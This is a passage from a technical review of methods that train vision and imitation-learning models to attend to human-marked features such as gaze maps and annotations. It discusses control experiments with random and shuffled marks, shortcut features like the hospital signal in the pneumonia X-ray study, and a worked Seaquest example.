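Human marks may still have had small effects that don't show in the overall scores. With SCR, accuracy on the other kinds of answers was 48.0% with human marks and 45.1% with random ones, while random marks did better on yes-or-no questions. But the penalty without marks, a simple regulariser, scored 47.8% on the same answers, so any advantage of human marks over it was tiny. On VQAv2, HINT lost less accuracy with human marks than with random ones, though Shrestha and colleagues don't report a significance test for the difference.

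To measure grounding directly, they checked whether the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. Even with human marks, most correct answers failed this check (70.24% of HINT's and 80.22% of SCR's). The wrong marks gave higher failure rates, and a region picked at random from the 36 in Wu and Mooney's system would fail about 92% of the time, so the human marks did have some influence.

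HINT also did little to bring the model's ranking of regions closer to the human one. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 for the ordinary model, 0.05 after training on fixed random marks and 0.10 after training on human marks. The experiment shows that human marks didn't cause HINT's gain, but a method that taught the marks more effectively might still benefit from them.

### A method that needs the right marks

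Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, tried to build such a method. They added four objectives to the usual loss for wrong answers.

| Objective | What the model receives | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the marked regions | The right answer |
| Uncertainty | Only the unmarked regions | Nearly equal probabilities for all answers |
| Invariance | The whole picture | Importance scores of zero for unmarked regions |
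| Alignment | The whole picture | Importance scores proportional to the human ones |

The sufficiency loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the uncertainty loss is the KL divergence from equal probabilities. The invariance loss, an exclusion constraint, is the sum of the absolute importance scores of unmarked regions. The alignment loss, a matching constraint, penalizes low cosine similarity. If people failed to mark a region the task requires, all four objectives would do harm. For example, if they left the oxygen gauge in *Seaquest* unmarked, sufficiency would train the agent to choose the right action without the gauge, and uncertainty would train it to treat the gauge as uninformative.

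Ying and colleagues used three datasets and changed the mix of questions and answers between training and the shifted test. They chose their final settings on data that resembled the training set, so they couldn't tune the method to the shift. The table leaves out yes-or-no and number questions for VQA-HAT.

| Accuracy on the shifted test | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
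| No marks, random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

HINT and SCR showed no reliable benefit here, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues' findings. VisFIS beat every version that didn't use human marks on all three datasets. It also raised accuracy when the test data had the same distribution as the training data, from 71.4% to 72.8% on CLEVR-XAI and from 51.8% to 54.8% on GQA, so relying less on the training set's answer patterns can't explain its gains.

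Comparing the correct marks only with random ones would exaggerate their benefit, because random marks made VisFIS worse than no marks at all. Most of that harm came from the sufficiency objective, which then trains the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. When the researchers randomised the marks for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI, the shifted score fell from 43.8% with correct marks to 36.7% for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. For invariance, it rose slightly to 44.2%. The invariance objective, which excludes unmarked regions, may therefore have worked only as a regulariser, if it helped at all.

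Only the VQA-HAT marks came directly from people recording what they needed to see. The CLEVR-XAI marks came from the program that generated the pictures, and the GQA marks came from the objects named in the program behind each question. The gain over the best version without marks was 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. But VQA-HAT also had less than half as much training data, so the smaller gain may not be due to mistakes in the human marks. The study is good evidence that accurate marks can help, but weaker evidence that ordinary human marks do.

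### When agreement with people predicts accuracy

Across the CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how well its importance scores matched the human marks was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The full VisFIS model was the most accurate, but its scores matched the marks less well than those of the model trained without marks (a correlation of about 0.23 compared with 0.29).

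Ying and colleagues found that agreement with people predicted a model's accuracy when the importance scores also described the model's behaviour well. They checked the scores with the same two tests used on highlights, keeping only the supposedly important regions and then removing them. For answers whose scores did well on these tests, the chance of being right rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to about 90% at the highest. For answers whose scores did badly, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't show that making a model agree with people would make it more accurate.

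A shifted test doesn't guarantee grounding either. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), a common model answered 44.6% of questions correctly on one shifted version of GQA, but about two-thirds of those correct answers didn't depend properly on the relevant objects. Reich and Schultz built a stricter test by changing the description the model received of the object in question. If the answer was "cat", they replaced the cat's description with a dog's, and "dog" became the right answer. The same model scored 16.3% on this test. Its score rose to 64.4% after training on inputs that reliably described the relevant objects, with no change to the mix of answers. In that case, better inputs solved much of the problem without any constraint on attention.

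### Shuffled gaze in 2026

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer, which classifies images by dividing them into patches, to match maps of human attention for 10,000 pictures. The maps were based on computer-mouse movements instead of eye tracking. A control model went through the same training, but with each map paired with the wrong picture. The model trained on the correct pairs matched human attention better than both the control and the original model on all five measures, so pairing each map with the right picture mattered.

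Shuffled maps also made the model somewhat more human-like. Humans look more at people and animals than at objects, and this preference was 0.021 in the original model, 0.025 with shuffled maps and 0.029 with correct ones. Half of the increase therefore appeared with shuffled maps, and without this control Knights could have credited all of it to the correct ones.

The correct maps didn't improve classification accuracy, which stayed about the same as the original model's on ordinary pictures, distorted pictures and pictures with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. The training made this result more likely, since it updated only the attention weights and penalised changes to the model's final representation. In an older kind of image network, a similar procedure lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. There was no shuffled control for that network, so it's unclear whether the maps or the procedure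 caused the drop.

In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found a case where correct gaze changed where a model looked without making it more accurate. They tracked 58 people's eyes over 7,109 trials in which people read charts, counted objects and searched pictures. A large model then wrote reasoning for each trial, with coordinates for the evidence behind each step, and a smaller model learned to imitate this reasoning.

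A gaze alignment score of 1 bit means that the model's coordinates make the places people looked twice as likely, on average, as an even spread over the picture would.

| How the reasoning used gaze | Accuracy | Gaze alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 55.5% | 0.46 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| A step for every look | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| A step for every look, gaze shuffled between examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
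| Gaze as an optional guide | 65.3% | 0.84 |

When the reasoning had to include every look, correct gaze did not improve accuracy over gaze from other examples. Both versions were about eight points less accurate than the version without gaze.

Gaze worked better as an optional guide, when the large model could ignore some of the places people had looked at and add others. Accuracy was then 1.1 points higher than without gaze. With shuffled gaze, this version's accuracy was 63.4%, which suggests that correct gaze helped a little. The evidence is limited because Sarch and colleagues give no margin of error for the shuffled version's accuracy, and the margins for the other versions come from testing the same trained model repeatedly rather than from retraining it.

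They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and a valid format but not similarity to gaze. The accuracy advantage disappeared, and both the gaze-guided and no-gaze models reached 68.8%. The gaze-guided model still had better gaze alignment (1.15 compared with 0.99). It also made a correct claim and pointed to the right place for it in 74.9% of sampled steps, compared with 70.5% for the no-gaze model. Another AI model judged these steps and agreed with two human raters about 85% of the time.

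These results are more favourable to gaze, since more reliable pointers to the evidence would help a person check the model's work. But the researchers didn't apply reinforcement learning to a model trained on shuffled gaze, so something else about the gaze-guided training, such as its slightly different instructions, could have caused the difference.

The no-gaze model's alignment also rose during reinforcement learning, from 0.71 to 0.99. Learning to answer correctly was enough to bring it closer to where people had looked. The share of its points that fell near a human look barely changed (78.2% before and 79.8% after), so most of the improvement came from covering more of the places people had looked.

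### Reading a table of results

Suppose five projects run all the controls. Each cell in this invented table gives accuracy on an ordinary test, then on a shifted one. Each score is an average over enough training runs that only differences of more than one point matter.

| Training | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 80 / 50 | 80 / 50 | 80 / 50 | 80 / 50 | 80 / 50 |
| Human marks | 76 / 58 | 84 / 58 | 83 / 56 | 85 / 42 | 74 / 43 |
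| Random marks | 76 / 58 | 79 / 49 | 80 / 50 | 80 / 50 | 79 / 49 |
| Inverted marks | 76 / 58 | 72 / 41 | 76 / 45 | 77 / 53 | 83 / 57 |
| Shuffled marks | 76 / 58 | 79 / 49 | 83 / 56 | 80 / 50 | 79 / 49 |
| Unrelated regulariser | 76 / 58 | 80 / 51 | 80 / 51 | 80 / 51 | 80 / 50 |

Project A reproduces the HINT result. Human marks raise the score on the shifted test by eight points, but so does every alternative tested, and every version loses accuracy on the ordinary test. So the developer can stop collecting marks and use the regulariser.

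In project B, only the human marks help, and they help on both tests. This is evidence that the marks caused the gain, but not that every mark is right, since good marks on some features can outweigh an omission elsewhere.

Project C also gains from human marks, but marks from other examples work equally well. The benefit must come from something the marks have in common, such as a preference for the centre of the picture. A single average map for all pictures might give the same benefit with very little effort.

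In project D, the model trained with human marks has the best ordinary score in the table and the worst shifted score in the human-marks column. Shuffling the marks removes both effects, so the model learned from the marks on each particular example. People probably marked a spurious feature. A developer who ran only the ordinary test would have judged this project the most successful of the five.

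In project E, human marks hurt the model's performance on both tests, while inverted marks improve it. This suggests that people left out something the task requires, like the oxygen gauge in *Seaquest*. Without testing inverted marks, the developer could easily have concluded that guiding the model's attention doesn't help with this task.

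## Deciding what to do with a disputed feature

Annotations and tests can disagree in two ways. A model may rely on a feature that nobody marked, and the developer then has to find out whether the feature is a shortcut or something people missed. People may also have marked a feature that the task doesn't seem to need, and the developer then has to decide what to do with the mark.

### A network that recognised the hospital

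Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained deep learning models on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from an Indiana University network for an outside test. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

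The scores below are AUCs (areas under the curve). Here the AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | – | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | – | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
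| Nothing; ranks X-rays by hospital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The network trained on both sources looked excellent on the pooled test set, but at each hospital it did only about as well as a network trained there alone. Pooling explains the gap, because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If each X-ray with pneumonia is paired at random with one without, ranking Mount Sinai above NIH gives the right order in 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing is right half the time. Ranking by hospital therefore scores about 0.86 without any information about the lungs.

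Networks can easily identify the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH. Many parts of the image indicated the hospital, including the labels that mark the patient's left or right side, so masking the labels would not have been enough.

To test whether a pneumonia network would use the difference, the researchers built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, the network's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is the study's best evidence of a shortcut, because the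 researchers changed only the suspected cause.

A doctor at Mount Sinai compares Mount Sinai patients with one another, so knowing the hospital can't help tell them apart. Using the hospital as a shortcut mainly misled people about how well the network performed. The network trained on both sources even had the highest score in Indiana, though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the differences in scores there could be due to chance.

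Removing a confirmed shortcut can also improve a model. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get front-to-back X-rays, so the beam's direction is a clue to the diagnosis. The network did better than an ordinary one on X-rays from outside hospitals.

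### A signal that doctors could not read

Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the retina. It predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, according to the review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health*, although eye doctors had not known how to tell sex from such a photograph. If a developer had asked those doctors to mark the relevant regions and penalised the network for using anything else, the network would have had almost no information to use.

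A high score doesn't prove that the signal is real, since the pneumonia network had one too. The attention maps don't prove it either. They highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, but such maps can only suggest what a network uses. It helps to ask whether a shortcut could produce the score. Recognising the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia because pneumonia rates differed almost thirtyfold between hospitals. The proportion of men probably differs much less between eye clinics. If men made up 45% of patients at one clinic and 60% at another of the same size, ranking patients by clinic would give an AUC of only about 0.58.

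Researchers can tell the two cases apart by testing the model in places that supplied no training data, where the suspected shortcut no longer works. A model that uses a real difference between men's and women's retinas should still work with new clinics and cameras, but one that relies on a local habit of photographing them differently should do worse. *In-depth analysis of research hotspots and emerging trends in AI* notes that Poplin's results were consistent across two validation datasets. But those photographs came from the same two sources as the training data, so this is a weaker test than the one in Indiana.

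A real signal can still act as a shortcut in another task. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) used retinal images from 3,000 Qatari citizens to predict traits such as blood pressure and sex hormone levels. Age and sex affected the predictions. A network that seems to measure a hormone level from the retina may partly be detecting the patient's sex and estimating the level from that, which doesn't help a doctor who already knows the patient's sex.

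### Automatic checks for shortcuts in text

Interventions are easier in text, because a program can rewrite a sentence without a suspect phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole process:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false.
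2. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern but keep the meaning, and another model checks the result.
4. The program measures how far the classifier's probability for the predicted label falls.

Researchers tested whether classifiers that judge how two sentences relate, as in e-SNLI, rely on patterns that predict a label. Of ten such patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One of the ten was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher with this pattern than without it, yet neither classifier relied on it. A strong correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a model uses it.

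On film reviews, the procedure tested 13 patterns and found that the classifiers relied on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the task is about words of praise and blame. But a rewrite that keeps the meaning has to replace "superb" with another word of praise, so the result shows only that the classifiers didn't depend on particular words. They could still have relied on praise in general.

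These checks show whether a model uses a pattern, but not whether the task needs it. The language model's judgment that the pattern shouldn't matter could also be wrong. A test under changed conditions helps here too. Ravuru and Srivastava used a test in which shared words often suggest the wrong answer. Training BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its accuracy on this test by 12.6 percentage points, to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary examples by at most 1.2 points.

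The procedure misses anything that can't be expressed in a line of code, such as topic or style. A rewrite can also change more than the pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the original label.

### Predictive but fragile features

People can't mark features they can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain many such features and that classifiers depend on them. An adversarial example is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues trace these errors to real patterns in the data, whereas earlier work tended to treat them as quirks of the models.

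They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change, δ, to every picture:

average of [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

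Two features can both average 0.5 but differ in robustness. The first is robust if an adversary can lower it by only 0.1, because it still averages 0.4. If the adversary can lower the second by 0.8, its average falls to −0.3 and it points to the wrong class.

To show that fragile features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a random new label, then changed the picture very slightly so that an ordinary classifier would give it that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary test pictures with the right labels. The new labels had nothing to do with what the training pictures visibly showed, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

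The researchers also built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on it produced a classifier that was much harder to fool. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this classifier was less accurate on untouched photographs. Fragile features can therefore be necessary for the best accuracy on such photographs but harmful where someone may tamper with the input.

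Others doubt that these features are as alien, or as real, as Ilyas and colleagues suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes artefacts of the dataset from small patterns that look meaningless but are connected to recognisable features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the original interpretation, as its title states. People may also be able to perceive such patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of them.

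A developer can test disputed features without settling this argument. Testing on pictures from a new source will expose most artefacts, and making small changes, such as recompressing the files, will show how fragile the other features are.

### When people marked something the task doesn't need

In the opposite dispute, players often look at some display, but agents score equally well with and without it. The developer should first rule out weak agents, short games and substitute features as explanations. If the result stands, the developer has several options for the mark.

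The simplest option is to delete the feature from the annotation. This is safe with a coverage constraint, but an exclusion or matching constraint would then push the model away from the feature, which could do harm if the test was wrong. It is better to record "no opinion" and leave the feature out of the penalty. In the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, for example, this means setting the feature's mask entry to zero. Throwing out whole annotations is riskier than deleting a single feature, and it was the least successful change that Carton and colleagues tried with highlights.

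Another choice is to weaken the constraint. In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) turn each Atari screen into statements with probabilities, such as "the player is close to an enemy", and multiply each statement's probability by a gaze score. For a statement about one object, the score is the share of predicted gaze that falls on that object. For two objects with shares s₁ and s₂, it is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). The system then learns weights for handwritten rules that connect statements to actions.

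Adding gaze raised the average score from 2,519 to 6,308 in *Asterix* and from 24.6 to 30.0 in *Freeway*. In *Seaquest* it rose from 454 to 502, a difference well within the spread of the scores. The weighting can also suppress a feature almost completely. If 1% of the gaze falls on the oxygen gauge, the weighting shrinks a 95% probability that oxygen is low to about 1%, and any rule that depends on that probability has almost no effect. A minimum multiplier of, say, 0.5 would keep such rules effective.

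### Letting the model decide when to use gaze

*Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) adds a gate to a cloned agent that, like AGIL, predicts a player's gaze. The gate outputs 1 or 0 for each frame, and the agent multiplies the gaze map by this number. The network that chooses the action receives the result along with features from the whole screen. The gate learns from errors in predicting the player's actions. In *Breakout*, it switched gaze on as the ball came down towards the paddle and off as the ball moved away.

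| Game | No gaze | Gaze in every frame (AGIL) | Random gate | Learned gate | Frames where the learned gate used gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 247 | 410 | 408 | 608 | 37% |
| *Breakout* | 1.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 37% |
| *Centipede* | 528 | 12,099 | 7,086 | 13,023 | 37% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 265 | 1,008 | 542 | 1,258 | 27% |
| *Phoenix* | 4,461 | 3,503 | 4,019 | 4,905 | 23% |
| *Seaquest* | 104 | 233 | 231 | 305 | 7% |

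The learned gate clearly beat constant gaze in four games. Thammineni and colleagues also count *Centipede*, with p < 0.01, but the averages and spreads they report for 30 games give a p-value of about 0.4.

It is less clear that the learned gate chose good moments to use gaze. The random gate used gaze in half of the frames, far more often than the learned one, so the learned gate may have won simply by using gaze less. In *Seaquest*, a fair control would use gaze in a random 7% of frames to match the learned gate.

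The oxygen gauge stays visible even when the gate is open, and nothing is hidden when it is closed. But the gate can only accept or reject a gaze map, not correct it. It can also suffer from causal confusion, because it learns from the same recordings as the rest of the agent. If drivers glance at the brake light while braking, those glances help predict braking, so the gate will learn to let them through.

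### Asking people to point or explain

A developer can also go back to the person. In Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, the teacher sticks small printed markers on important objects before demonstrating a task to a robot arm, and names important objects aloud while demonstrating it. Training has two phases:

1. A program finds the marked and named objects in each image and blacks out everything else. The robot learns to imitate the teacher from these masked images. Some of its internal features also have to match the positions of the markers.
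2. A second network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

In a user study, ten people each taught for five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. They gave about nine demonstrations with them and 11 without. Dai and colleagues then trained robots on equal amounts of teaching time and tested them on carrying a cup to a coffee machine. The robots succeeded in more than 77% of attempts with markers and speech, compared with about 40% for ordinary cloning. Each method had only 27 attempts, and eight of the ten teachers had dealt with robots before. The researchers didn't test wrong or random markers in this study, so it can't show how much the choice of objects mattered.

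The method assumes that the teacher identifies every key object. If the right action depends on a light on the coffee machine and the teacher forgets to mention it, the first phase blacks out the light and the second trains the robot to ignore it in full images. Naming an unnecessary object does less harm because the robot can learn not to use it, but a spurious object could still mislead the robot.

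A teacher could explain in words what a gaze map doesn't show, such as whether a light's colour matters or only its position. But CIVIL uses the teacher's words only to find the object, so the robot still has to learn from the demonstrations that the colour matters. For a single disputed feature, a developer might learn more by asking the teacher what would change if the feature were different.

### Marks from a vision-language model

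Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replace the human annotator with a model that reads images and text. It looks at 25 frames from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A separate detector then tracks these objects. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model sees the new frame and the expert's action, and picks the objects that matter for that action. The program turns its choices into a map, g, that is close to 1 near the chosen objects and close to 0 elsewhere. The map also includes fainter traces of the objects' positions over the previous four frames. Training adds an exclusion constraint:

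λ × ‖(1 − g) × ψ²‖

Here ψ is the network's activity at each position. Activity costs nothing where g is 1 and the full amount where it is 0.

In a driving simulator, the average score rose from 47.8 to 62.4 on routes from the training data and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new routes. That was about two points better than the best method using human gaze, but the standard errors were 3.9 and 2.8, so the difference could be due to chance. Much of the improvement came from the traces of earlier frames. Without them, the score on familiar routes was 49.8, barely better than with no marks. On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, compared with eight for ordinary cloning.

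Gong and colleagues point out that the vision-language model judges only the first frame of each stretch. The map may therefore still leave out a pedestrian who later steps from the pavement into the road. The detector also failed to find the robot's own gripper, so the researchers had to train another detector for it. Showing the model the expert's action adds a further risk, because a model asked what matters for braking could pick the brake light.

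A vision-language model may also reflect people's expectations, such as that coins are good and fire is dangerous, but its errors should differ somewhat from those in gaze data. For example, a model trained on text about *Seaquest* might list the oxygen gauge even though players seldom look at it, which would make the model a useful check on the gaze data.

### Should models have to use features people recognise?

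The best argument for relying on a person's judgment is that people sometimes know things the data can't show. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands 10 cm to the left of the cup. "Reach for the cup" and "reach 10 cm to the right of the bowl" then fit the demonstrations equally well, as does any mixture of the two. More demonstrations of the same kind can't show which rule is right, but a person can say so in one word. Dai and colleagues prove this limit of demonstrations for linear models. They state the result for any correlation between the objects, but the proof needs an exact relationship. If the relationship were looser, some demonstrations would distinguish the rules, and enough of them would show which is right.

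People can also check a model more easily if it uses features they recognise. A doctor can object to a pneumonia network that relies on a label at the edge of the X-ray, but not to one that relies on a pattern too faint to see. This only helps if the constraint changes which features the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues warn that making only the explanations look sensible hides predictive features the model still relies on. In their view, explanations that are both meaningful to people and true to the model have to come from how it is trained.

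However, a model restricted to the features people judge important will miss useful ones that they overlook. A model limited to the areas doctors marked could not have used the retinal signal for sex, and one limited to where players look could not use the oxygen gauge. Such restrictions may also reduce accuracy, as removing fragile features did for classifiers.

Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *EVA*, studied the trade-off between accuracy and human-like gaze. EVA classifies small pictures from a short series of glimpses, each with a sharp centre and a blurred surround. It learns where to look next from whether its answers are right, without any human gaze data. An image network interprets the sharp centre of each glimpse, and two other parts control how widely EVA explores and how much each glimpse affects the answer. The human-likeness score compares EVA's glimpses with people's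 gaze, allowing for the habit of looking at the centre of the picture.

| Version | Accuracy | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Older glimpse model (RAM) | 62.3% | −0.041 |
| EVA with only the image network | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| EVA without the image network | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| Full EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| Full EVA with a pretrained image network | 76.1% | 0.080 |

Pan and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", a trade-off between accuracy and human-like gaze. Some of their results fit this description, such as the pretrained version, which had a more human-like gaze than the standard one but was 3.6 points less accurate. Yet full EVA beat the version with only the image network on both measures, and it was slightly more accurate than two ordinary networks that saw the whole picture (78.0% and 78.5%). Across the nine versions of EVA they tested, the correlation between accuracy and human-likeness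 is almost exactly zero.

So accurate models can have human-like gaze, at least on small pictures of single objects. Because EVA never trained on gaze, the study doesn't show that forcing a model to follow human gaze is harmless. In the robot experiments by Pani and colleagues, a strong gaze constraint made performance much worse.

Whether to constrain the model should depend on why the person objects to the feature. A radiologist who says that the labels will look different at another hospital is making a prediction about the conditions of use. A developer can test that prediction, and it could justify an exclusion constraint. An eye doctor who says that nobody can see a patient's sex in a retina is describing the limits of human vision, which isn't a reason to exclude the feature. If mistakes would be serious and the developer can't test the model under new conditions, it may be worth giving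 up some accuracy for a model that people can check.

### One feature from start to end

This invented example applies the whole decision process to the *Seaquest* oxygen gauge. A developer has gaze recordings from good players, who rarely look at the gauge, and an agent whose saliency map highlights it. As in the earlier example, the sky reddens as oxygen runs low in the training version of the game but not in the released version.

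1. **Define the feature and the conditions of use.** The feature is the oxygen level as shown by the gauge. The agent will see one frame at a time and play full games of the released version.

2. **Check that the model uses it.** The developer sets the gauge to nearly empty on 200 screens and changes nothing else. The agent heads for the surface on 168 of them, compared with 12 when the gauge is left alone. If the numbers had been similar, the saliency map would have been misleading, and there would have been no evidence that the agent used the gauge.

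3. **Check whether the task needs it.** The developer trains skilled agents with and without the gauge, and also with and without its possible substitute, the sky.

| What the agent can see, besides enemies | Score in the training version | Score in the released version |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge and sky | 9,600 | 7,000 |
| Gauge only | 9,600 | 9,500 |
| Sky only | 9,500 | 3,900 |
| Neither | 3,900 | 3,900 |

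In the training version, removing the gauge alone barely affects the agent's performance, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded, in line with the gaze data, that the gauge doesn't matter. Removing both features shows that the agent needs at least one of them.

4. **Test where the suspected shortcut fails.** In the released version, only the gauge still works. The gauge is therefore required and the sky is spurious. The agent that could see both did worse than the one that saw only the gauge, because it had partly relied on the sky.

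5. **Ask the people who made the marks.** The players say that they count the seconds between trips to the surface. This explains why they omitted the gauge, and an agent that sees one frame at a time can't do the same. If they had said that the released game sometimes hides the gauge, the developer would have had to go back to step 1 and change the conditions.

6. **Correct the marks and choose a constraint.** The developer marks the gauge as relevant and penalises use of the sky, since there is now evidence against it. For everything else, the developer uses the gaze data in a coverage constraint, so the agent remains free to use things the players didn't look at.

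7. **Retrain with controls.** With limited training data, agents score 6,200 in the released version with no marks and 4,100 with a constraint to match the original gaze maps. With the corrected marks they score 9,000. When the developer keeps the two corrections but shuffles the gaze maps between screens, the score is 8,900, about the same. Nearly all of the gain came from the instructions about the gauge and the sky, so the developer keeps those and stops recording gaze.
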